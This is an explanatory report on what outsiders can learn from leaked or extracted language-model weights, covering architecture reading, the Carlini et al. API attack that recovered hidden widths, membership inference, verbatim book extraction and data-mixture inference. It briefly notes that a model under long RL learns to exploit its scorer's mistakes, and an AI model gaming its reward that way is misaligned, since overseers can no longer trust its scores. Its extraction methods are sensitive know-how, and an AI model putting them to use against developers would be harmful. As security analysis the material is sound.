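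Developers put small models on phones and computers so that the models can run without sending the user's data to a server. This also puts the weights within reach of the device's owner. In 2020 *Mind Your Weight(s)* reported an attempt to extract protected machine-learning models from 29 mobile apps while the apps were running. The attempt succeeded with 18, and another 347 apps used the same models and protection. Encryption often failed because an app has to decrypt its model to use it, which leaves a readable copy in memory.

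Most of these models were much smaller than today's, but the weakness remains. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes running language models inside a protected area of the phone's processor that the ordinary operating system can't read. On the test device, this lengthened the wait for the first token by 5 to 28% on average, depending on the model and task, compared with an optimized version that ran outside the protected area.

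The best-known case of a proprietary language model taken from users' machines is Gemini Nano, a version of Gemini that Google scaled down for phones and browsers. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) lists two sizes for the original version, 1.8 and 3.25 billion weights. In June 2024, Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* mentioned an unofficial copy of the weights extracted from Chrome. A Hugging Face page titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* gives the location of the file, weights.bin, and instructions for running it from a web page hosted on the user's own computer. Canary is Chrome's experimental edition.

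Taking the file required little skill. Willison (2024), in *Chrome Prompt Playground*, found a model file of about 1.7 gigabytes in an ordinary folder after turning on the feature. That size would fit the larger Nano model at about 4 bits per weight or the smaller one at about 8, so it doesn't show which one Chrome had downloaded. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) confirms that weights.bin is Gemini Nano, which supports the uploader's account but doesn't authenticate that particular copy. The uploader's page has no findings about the larger Gemini models.

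An employee of one customer leaked Miqu, whereas Google itself sends Gemini Nano to users. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* explains that the browser regularly downloads new versions of the model and, for some features, downloads LoRA weights separately from the base model. Someone could therefore collect successive versions and would not need a method like Spectral DeTuning to separate the base model from the LoRA weights.

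Google has since published the weights, architecture and tokenizer of the two small Gemma 4 models it offers for phones. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes the open Gemma 4 models as the foundation of the next Gemini Nano. Someone who extracts the new Nano from a phone will probably find a tuned version of a public model and learn only what Google changed.

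## Architecture and training methods: what the file shows and leaves out

Anyone with a working copy of a model has its architecture, but the training recipe is much harder to recover. Although the recipe shaped every weight, outsiders have worked out very little about training recipes from weights alone.

### Reading the architecture

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is called the model's width. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

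If a leaked model came without its configuration settings, someone could still read most of them from the weights, because a model file stores the weights as labeled matrices whose sizes depend on the architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good test case because OpenAI published its settings. The file has matrices for 36 layers, each with 128 feed-forward experts. The embedding matrix, which converts tokens to vectors, has 201,088 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and 2,880 columns, which is the model's width.

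The sizes of the attention matrices show what type of attention the model uses. Attention compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier tokens, then combines the "values" of the tokens that match. In the original transformer design, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are all the same size. In gpt-oss-120b, the query matrix produces 4,096 numbers and the key and value matrices each produce only 512, so eight sets of queries must share each set of keys and values. Engineers call this grouped-query attention and use it to save memory.

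Multiplying out the sizes should give the total number of weights. The only size still missing is the inner width of an expert. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, a comparison based on OpenAI's released code and reports, lists it as also 2,880. An expert consists of three matrices, so it has about 24.9 million weights (3 × 2,880 × 2,880).

| Part | Calculation | Result (billions) | OpenAI's figure (billions) |
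|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 24.9 million × 128 experts × 36 layers | 114.66 | 114.71 |
| Attention | 2,880 × (4,096 + 512 + 512 + 4,096) × 36 layers | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Token matrices, input and output | 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Total | | 116.78 | 116.83 |

The small shortfall comes from parts the calculation leaves out, such as the matrices that choose experts for each token.

Some settings don't affect the size of any matrix. The model uses four experts per token, and attention in every second layer covers only the last 128 tokens, but the matrices would be the same size with eight experts per token or a 1,000-token window. Without a configuration file, an outsider would have to try different values and see which gave the lowest perplexity, as the Miqu user did with the position setting.

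An unfamiliar design is harder to reconstruct. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a new formula for scoring experts and a step that rescales the rows and columns of certain matrices 20 times. The weights don't include the formula or the number of repetitions, so someone who stole only the weights would also need the program that runs the model, or would have to guess both correctly.

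The architecture occasionally hints at the training history as well. Raschka noticed that OpenAI's 20-billion and 120-billion-weight models differ only in their numbers of layers and experts, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models differ in many more ways. Raschka speculates that OpenAI may have made the smaller model by starting to train the larger one, removing some layers and experts, and training the rest further. Raschka also suggests a more mundane explanation, that removing layers and experts was simply the easiest way to design a smaller model.

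### How much of the architecture was secret anyway

In 2023 OpenAI and Google declined to publish the architectures of GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Outsiders could still measure part of a closed model through its public interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for a dollar or two each. OpenAI confirmed both widths.

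The attack relies on the last step of the computation, in which the model multiplies a list of h numbers by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list that the earlier layers produce from it, and h is the width. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but every set of scores is a mixture of the same h columns of W, so the scores can vary in at most h independent ways. After about h prompts, every new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting scores for a few thousand random prompts and counting how many sets are independent. When Carlini and colleagues did this with an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising at about 2,048 however many prompts they added.

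The researchers knew of no provider that returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers raised four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth reference token, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

The same data revealed the final matrices of ada, for $4, and babbage, for $12, apart from an unknown linear transformation. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at an estimated cost of $200 and $800, but agreed not to publish them. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the final layer, because the layers before it aren't simple multiplications.

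Their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how providers responded. The researchers reported the problem in December 2023. Google changed its interface after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combine raising tokens' scores with asking for log-probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never let users adjust scores, so its models were not exposed to the attack.

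A leaked file reveals far more than this attack did, but the extra numbers may not help a rival much. Raschka saw little unusual in gpt-oss at first glance and observed that leading developers use the same basic architecture with small changes, perhaps partly because employees move between them. OpenAI's 20-billion-weight model and Alibaba's Qwen3 model of similar size have almost the same components in different proportions. The OpenAI model has 24 layers with 32 large experts each, while the Qwen3 model has 48 layers with 128 small experts each. Raschka suspects that most improvements come from data and algorithms rather than architecture.

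### How long a design lasts

Knowledge of an architecture can go out of date quickly. For example, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V4 in 2026, then described another model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| | V3 | V4 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Many small experts, some always in use | Kept, with minor changes | Kept |
| Attention | Multi-head latent attention | Two new kinds that compress earlier text | One revised kind, with data shared across layers |
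| Connections between layers | Conventional | New design | Revised design |
| Training to predict several tokens ahead | Yes | Unchanged | Dropped from the main training run |

A rival who had only DeepSeek-V3's file and assumed that V4 had the same design would have been right about the experts but wrong about the attention. Anyone can check this because DeepSeek publishes its designs. But a rival with an old file from a closed developer could not tell which parts the developer had since replaced.

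Some details stay in use much longer. For example, OpenAI's practice of alternating between full attention and attention to a short window of text follows the design of GPT-3, from 2020.

Training methods also carry over, sometimes even when the architecture changes. V4.1-Flash has a substantially different architecture from V4, but DeepSeek reports that it used the same post-training algorithms for both and that "all substantive changes lie instead in the data pipeline." The file contains neither the algorithms nor the pipeline.

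### Calculating a setting from the weights

Researchers have one exact method for recovering a training setting from finished weights. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, applied it to models that a developer trains by minimizing

L(w) + λR(w)

where w stands for the weights. The loss L measures how badly the model fits its training data, and the penalty R, often the sum of the squared weights, discourages large weights. The developer chooses λ, which controls how much the penalty counts.

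At the minimum, a tiny change to any weight leaves the total unchanged, so the two gradients (the rates at which L and λR change with each weight) must cancel out:

∇L + λ∇R = 0

This gives one equation per weight and only one unknown, λ. The value that fits all the equations best is

λ = −(∇R · ∇L) / (∇R · ∇R)

Suppose a model has a single weight, its training data make the loss (w − 3)², and the penalty is w². If the finished weight is 2, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 and the gradient of the penalty is 2 × 2 = 4. The formula gives λ = 8/16 = 0.5. But the 3 came from the training data. If the data had made the loss (w − 4)², the same finished weight would give λ = 1. An attacker who has the weights but not the data can't tell whether λ was 0.5 or 1.

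Wang and Gong assumed that the attacker had the data, for instance as a customer who had uploaded it to a training service. In tests on six small datasets, the method recovered λ for several kinds of regression with relative errors below 0.01%. It also worked on three-layer neural networks. The error grew as the weights moved away from the exact minimum. Rounding the weights also increased the error, so the calculation would be less accurate on a quantized copy.

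The method doesn't carry over easily to large language models. An outsider would need the training data, which may run to tens of trillions of tokens. The weights are also not at a minimum of one fixed objective, because developers usually pass over the data only once and stop when the budget runs out, and post-training then moves the weights toward different goals. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, instead of adding a penalty to the loss. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) mentions work that treats the resulting weights as a moving average of training updates, which the gradient formula does not describe.

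An outsider could probably guess better from published recipes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), for example, starts from a single pass over the data with a weight decay of 0.1. Other settings, such as the size of each training step, don't appear in the formula. Two training runs that reach the same minimum by different routes have identical weights.

Researchers in weight-space learning train one network to predict the properties of others from their weights. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites studies on predicting a network's accuracy and on monitoring its progress through training. Such a predictor needs many example networks with known training histories, but developers have published complete histories for few large language models.

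A language model asked to interpret a leaked file could also name the correct dataset without understanding the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that the model may guess correctly because it already knows which public datasets are common.

### Estimating the amount of training data

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how many tokens a developer used, but they need more than the file. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. Two of them go into making the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weight. If N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens, the total computation C is about 6ND, so

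D ≈ C / 6N

For gpt-oss-120b, N is 5.13 billion, because the model uses only four experts per layer at a time. An outsider can calculate that from the file. C is not in the file. OpenAI's model card says that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic and used 40% of the chips' capacity, then

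C ≈ 2.1 million × 3,600 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

D ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5.13 × 10⁹) ≈ 200 trillion tokens

If training used 16-bit arithmetic, in which the chips are half as fast, the estimate would fall to about 100 trillion. Developers often save memory by repeating part of the calculation, which would raise the six operations to about eight and lower the estimate to about 75 trillion. If the chips also ran at 20% of capacity instead of 40%, the estimate would be under 40 trillion. All four figures assume that OpenAI spent the whole 2.1 million hours on the first stage of training.

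OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss-120b on "trillions of tokens". For comparison, DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. If someone had leaked gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published the model card, outsiders would have known its number of parameters but had no figure for the computing time used to train it.

### What outsiders had to rediscover about DeepSeek-R1

Openly released models are a natural experiment in how much outsiders can learn from a model file. Outsiders have the weights, so anything they still struggle to reproduce was not easy to read from the file. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 along with a description of its main training stages.

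DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. DeepSeek had published the algorithm, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) noted that the company had not released the training data or the configurations.

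In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong report that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, scored 30 on AIME 2024 after they trained it with GRPO. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model, and the researchers suspected that its paper had left out important details. One problem was entropy collapse, in which the model's answers to a question become nearly identical, leaving few alternatives for training to reinforce. *VAPO* (2025), a later paper, describes entropy collapse as a challenge nobody had disclosed before DAPO.

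The researchers fixed the problems one at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give each token equal weight, instead of each answer | 42 |
| Skip questions the model always or never gets right | 50 |

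GRPO blocks further change to a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so unusual ideas become more common only slowly. Through experiments, the DAPO team arrived at a higher upper limit of 0.28. A January 2026 revision of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the limit for R1 as 10, which would let the same token rise to 0.11, and describes the setting as crucial. R1's weights had already been public for a year when the revision appeared.

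The team also had to supply its own data. It collected 17,000 mathematics questions and rewrote many of them to have whole-number answers, which a program can check reliably.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) is a more complete attempt at reproduction, planned in three steps: imitate the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, reproduce the reinforcement learning, and then repeat the full sequence of training stages from a base model. The project page marks only the first step, finished in May 2025, as complete. For this step, the team used R1 to write solutions to mathematics, coding and science problems, checked them, and published 350,000. A 7-billion-weight model trained on these solutions scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's equivalent on three of four benchmarks and lower on the fourth, MATH-500 (89.0 against 93.5). The team had to guess how many answers per question DeepSeek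 had sampled in its tests.

DeepSeek distilled its small models using 800,000 examples that it did not release, but other groups got similar results by distilling with replacement datasets. Zhang and colleagues list datasets of between 817 and 1.4 million examples, most of them with reasoning generated by R1. The largest dataset produced a 32-billion-weight model that scored 72.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for DeepSeek's. Imitating R1's behavior was therefore much easier than repeating its training. A rival with a leaked model can imitate it in the same way and get much of the benefit without learning how it was trained, but would need that training method, or one as good, to train a better model of its own.

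R1 is an imperfect stand-in for a leak because DeepSeek also disclosed its algorithm and the order of its training stages. A thief would probably have only the file and would have more to rediscover. Even so, the DAPO team published its results within two months of R1's release and surpassed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. Capable rivals may soon find a method for themselves even if the weights do not reveal it.

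### Know-how that leaves no readable trace

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's report on R1 describes two approaches that failed early in development. Outsiders know about these failures only because DeepSeek reported them. DeepSeek also explains that it avoided using a neural network to score R1's reasoning because, during long training, a model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. For the same reason, it used scores based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

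The order of events during training is similarly hard to recover. While training an earlier version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 of 10,400 steps, and the model's performance jumped. That change affected R1-Zero's final weights, but they contain no record of what was changed or when.

The file also leaves out the software used to filter training data. OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss with filters it had already built for GPT-4o. Someone testing the model might notice what information is missing, but could not reconstruct the rules for removing documents. Since OpenAI had used the same filters for at least two models, they seem to stay valuable from one generation to the next.

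Reinforcement learning also depends on environments, the collections of tasks and automatic checks in which a model practices. DeepSeek gathered 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, both competition sites. The sites don't publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate some. It kept only the tests that passed correct solutions and caught wrong ones. R1 learned from the results, but its weights don't contain the tests. Hugging Face had to generate its own for Codeforces problems.

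The software that runs the training affects its cost more than the weights it produces. For R1, DeepSeek built a system that checks finished answers while the model is still writing others, so that expensive chips don't sit idle. For V4, it wrote new low-level code that moves data between chips while calculations are running, instead of waiting for them to finish. An efficient system and a wasteful one could produce essentially the same weights, so a rival who copied the file would not learn from it how to train the next model as cheaply.

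## Recovering training data and data mixtures from weights

Training adjusts a model's weights to predict its training text, so leaked weights contain more information about the data than about the training procedures. Someone with the weights might try to find out whether the developer used a particular text, or to extract whole texts. A rival would probably care most about the data mixture, meaning the proportions of code, books, web pages and so on. Choosing those proportions takes extensive experiments that few organizations can afford, as Hayase, Liu and colleagues observed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024).

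### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference works because training on a text usually makes a model better at predicting it. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens and treats a high score as a sign that the model was trained on the text. But a plainly written recipe may score higher than a dense physics paper even if the developer used only the paper. A better test subtracts the score from a reference model that was not trained on the text, much like the test that matched students with their teachers.

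The ideal reference would be the same model trained on the same data without that one text. Outsiders never have such a model, but Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came close to creating one. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, along with its training data and the order in which the data was used. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with 7,814 documents inserted. They chose each document at random from a pair of similar length and difficulty. The institute's original model, trained on neither document from any pair, served as the reference.

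The table covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. The middle column gives the probability that a random inserted document scores higher than a random held-out one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, at the usual 5% significance level.

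| Reference model | Probability of correct ranking | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best method tested) | 0.566 | – |
| Checkpoint from before the repeated stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the basic test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents when applied to single documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a rival tested 100,000 documents, 200 of which the developer had used, the test would flag about 8 of those 200 and about 1,000 of the others.

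Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. The same test detected 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 41% of those repeated four times and 79% of those repeated eight times. The figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each.

Weak evidence from many documents also adds up, so 13 pairs can be enough to detect a collection. But the tester must have comparable documents that the developer did not use. Adding papers from arXiv, a site for scientific papers, to the training data raised the average log-probability of other arXiv papers by 0.042 per token. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.023. A tester without matched documents could easily mistake training on similar papers for training on the papers being tested.

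Training texts are probably harder to identify in larger models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers train larger models on more data with fewer passes, so each text leaves a weaker signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many reference models. On models with up to a billion weights, the probability that the attack ranked a training text above an unseen one stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

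Some older results look better than they should because the tests were flawed. Banaei and colleagues cite a study in which simple classifiers identified training texts better than the best published attacks did, without using the model. The training texts and comparison texts in those tests came from different periods or sources, so a classifier could tell them apart by topic or style.

An outsider with one leaked file from a closed developer would usually have no good reference model and could not train one without the developer's data. An earlier checkpoint would help a little. Post-training would not protect the developer much, since 89% of the average effect remained after Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full post-training recipe to their model.

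### Getting whole texts back out

If a model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book.

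The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is normally tiny. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%). A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model almost never predicts ordinary prose that confidently unless it has memorized the passage.

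Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The model generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given only its first few words.

Closed models have memorized books too. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, and that all three had memorized largely the same passages. A rival may therefore learn little from extracting books, since its own model has probably memorized them as well. The finding may matter more to other companies whose confidential documents ended up in the training data. Tishler (2026), in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, warns that outsiders might be able to retrieve those documents in the same way.

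No model could store all of its pretraining data word for word. At roughly four characters per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens come to about 60 terabytes of text, more than 400 times the size of the 16-bit file for its 70-billion-weight version. By contrast, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a fine-tuning dataset may be smaller than a gigabyte and that a large model can easily memorize it.

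Extraction also works best on texts the tester already has. If a leaked assistant produced a conversation from its developer's private training set, an outsider would have nothing to compare it with and might not realize it was a copy. A failed extraction proves little, because the model may have been trained on the text without memorizing it.

### What a tokenizer reveals about the mixture

Developers normally build the tokenizer before they train the model, and most use an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It splits a sample of text into bytes, counts every adjacent pair, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer has to list the merges in order, because software applies them in that order to split new text.

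Hayase and colleagues realized that the order also reveals what was in the sample. Suppose a developer trained a tokenizer on a mixture of English text and Python code, and an outsider has collected some of each. The invented counts below show how often four pairs occur per million characters.

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 50 | 10 |
| ( + ) | 5 | 40 |
| de + f | 4 | 24 |
| wh + o | 16 | 6 |

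If the tokenizer merged "t + h" before "( + )", then "t + h" must have been at least as frequent in the developer's sample. With x as the share of English,

50x + 10(1 − x) ≥ 5x + 40(1 − x)

which means that x is at least 0.4. If the tokenizer later merged "de + f" before "wh + o", then

4x + 24(1 − x) ≥ 16x + 6(1 − x)

and x is at most 0.6. Two comparisons have already narrowed the share of English to between 40% and 60%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives a comparison with every pair it beat. The outsider's text won't match the developer's exactly, so some comparisons will conflict. The method picks the proportions that violate them least.

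In tests on tokenizers with known data mixtures, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for ten languages and 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. Kinds of English are harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers used Wikipedia pages to analyze tokenizers built on general web text.

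They then analyzed the tokenizers of commercial models and estimated that 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. This analysis didn't require a leak, because companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate their costs.

A tokenizer may be trained on a different data mixture from the model's, though. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the original LLaMA's training data, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that they made up 23.1% of its tokenizer's. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a sample with more books. A mismatch can also leave "glitch tokens", which are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but rarely appear in the model's training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 have such tokens.

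Developers also reuse tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's choices rather than Meta's. Miqu's tokenizer was inherited from the original LLaMA through Llama 2. Analyzing it would reveal something about the sample Meta chose for that tokenizer, but nothing about the data Mistral added.

### Estimating the mixture from what the model writes

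A model trained on a lot of code tends to write more code when the prompt doesn't ask for anything in particular. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to infer a model's data mixture partly from such output. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only generated text. They prompt the model neutrally, sort its output into categories with a separate classifier, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes.

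Suppose the classifier labels 90% of web text correctly but mistakes 20% of book text for web text. If it labels 69% of the model's output as web text, the true share x satisfies

0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.69

so x is 0.7. With more categories, the method solves the same kind of equation for all of them together.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on open models whose developers had published their mixtures. They measured the overlap between the real and estimated proportions, which is 100% if the two are identical. The overlap was about 95% for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, whose training data was divided into six broad categories. It was 62% to 66% for three models with 17 categories, and 30% for a coding model with 87 programming languages.

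They also fixed every setting in advance and tried the method on OLMo-3, a newer model, where the overlap was 86%:

| Category | Real share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.88% | 75.37% |
| Books | 12.60% | 3.44% |
| GitHub code | 7.06% | 12.38% |
| StackExchange | 2.60% | 0.40% |
| arXiv | 0.82% | 0.09% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% |

The estimate for web pages is very close, but a rival who copied the rest would use about a quarter as many books and 200 times as much Wikipedia. High overlap is also fairly easy to get, because web pages dominate most mixtures. Guessing 100% web pages would score 77% on OLMo-3 and 95.5% on OLMo-2, the latter more than the method's 89%.

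The categories must also be distinguishable. When Luo and colleagues counted C4, a filtered version of the Common Crawl web archive, separately from the rest of Common Crawl, the overlap for LLaMA fell from 95% to 42%. The difference between filtered and unfiltered web text is the kind of detail a rival would like to know.

Since the method needs only text, an outsider could try it on a closed model through its public interface. But Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training may shift a model's output away from its pretraining data. A base model has not been post-trained, so leaking one would probably reveal more about the pretraining mixture than public access to the finished assistant does.

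### WARP and the direction of fine-tuning

An outsider who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model can also use the weights themselves. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses that direction to estimate the fine-tuning mixture. The outsider also needs a list of the possible kinds of data, called domains, and some labeled examples of each from the source the developer used.

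The method has three stages:

1. Create 15 artificial checkpoints between the base model and the fine-tuned one. The simplest way is to blend the weights, θₜ = (1 − α)·θ_base + α·θ_fine-tuned, with α rising in equal steps between 0 and 1.
2. At each checkpoint, calculate how training on each example would change the weights, and score how far that change would move the model toward the fine-tuned version. Rescale the scores at each checkpoint to a common range and average them within each domain.
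3. Convert the averages into proportions that add up to 1.

The score in the second stage is

m = (−g · v) / ‖v‖

Here v is the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the checkpoint's, and ‖v‖ is its length. Training on an example moves the weights in the direction −g, where g is the gradient of the loss on that example.

Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning moved them by (3, 4), a distance of 5. A sports article that would push the weights by (0.6, 0.8) scores (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 5 = 1. A business article that would push them by (0.8, −0.6) scores zero, because that push is at right angles to the fine-tuning change. If most sports articles score higher than most business articles, the developer probably used more sports articles.

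For the third stage, Huang and colleagues tried a fixed formula in which each domain's share grows exponentially with its average score. They also trained a small neural network to predict the proportions from the scores at all 15 checkpoints. To get training examples for this network, someone must first fine-tune other copies of the base model on known mixtures.

The researchers tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two old language models with a little over 100 million weights each. The four datasets were sentence pairs sorted by logical relation, news articles by topic, Yelp reviews by rating, and Yahoo questions by topic. Each dataset had between 3 and 10 classes, and each class counted as a domain. For each dataset, they drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned both models on 5,000 examples from each mixture. They trained the small neural network on 32 of the 40 mixtures and tested it on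 the other 8, rotating the groups until they had tested all 40.

The table shows the average error in a domain's share, where 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points. The WARP figures are for the best way of blending the weights.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference on each example | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
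| WARP with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP with the trained network had the lowest average error for both models, but its advantage varied by dataset. On GPT-2 Small with ten Yahoo topics, its error was 0.064, compared with 0.069 for guessing equal shares. Membership inference was more accurate than WARP on two of the four datasets for each model, though the researchers had tuned the membership inference threshold for the best detection accuracy, which an outsider could not easily do.

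Keeping the real intermediate checkpoints secret would not have protected the developer in these tests. The trained network's errors rose to 0.074 and 0.121 with real checkpoints instead of artificial ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the artificial checkpoints worked better because blending the weights gives a smooth path, while real training takes a noisy one.

Recovering the data mixture from a large developer's leaked model would be much harder. The tests used small models, a few thousand examples, a single round of fine-tuning and no quantized files. The researchers also sampled their labeled examples from the same datasets as the fine-tuning data. An outsider would have to guess which domains and sources the developer had used, and WARP would still assign the listed domains shares totaling 100% if the list were wrong.

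Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) predicted data mixtures without a base model in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*. They trained many tiny language models on different mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, then trained another network to predict the mixture from the weights. This network treats two models as the same if they differ only in the order of their internal units. Its average error was about 0.12, compared with nearly 0.20 for networks that take the weights as a plain list. But the language models had only 90,000 to 150,000 weights, and a 70-billion-weight model has over 400,000 times as many.

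### Finding data that works as well

A rival may not need to know what data the developer used if it can find other data that has the same effect. SELECT, a method from Morris and colleagues, looks for such data. It also compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, but it searches a public collection of texts instead of estimating proportions.

For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model first labels the public texts. SELECT then calculates how each text would change the weights and builds a set of texts that together would move the base model's weights toward those of the fine-tuned model. Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores worked badly because they were too similar to each other, so SELECT adds one text at a time, taking into account those already chosen. To save computation, it does these calculations only for the model's last layer.

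In the main tests, SELECT picked 1,000 texts from 10,000. The researchers trained the base model on them and compared the result with those from training on 1,000 random texts and from training on the real data. The first three rows give accuracy for GPT-2 Medium choosing among Wikipedia passages. The last two give perplexity (lower is better) for models fine-tuned on general web documents.

| Task | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
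|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The substitute data came fairly close to the real data on news topics and in the Llama tests, but not on the other two tasks. The fine-tuned model also labeled the random texts in the classification tests, so the improvement over them came from choosing better texts. The public collection also has to be suitable. When the candidates were film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy on news topics was only 36.3%.

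The texts SELECT chose were much better for training than randomly selected ones, but they did not closely resemble the developer's data. In the Llama tests, a measure of the distance in meaning between the chosen texts and that data was almost the same for SELECT (1.329) as for random selection (1.331).

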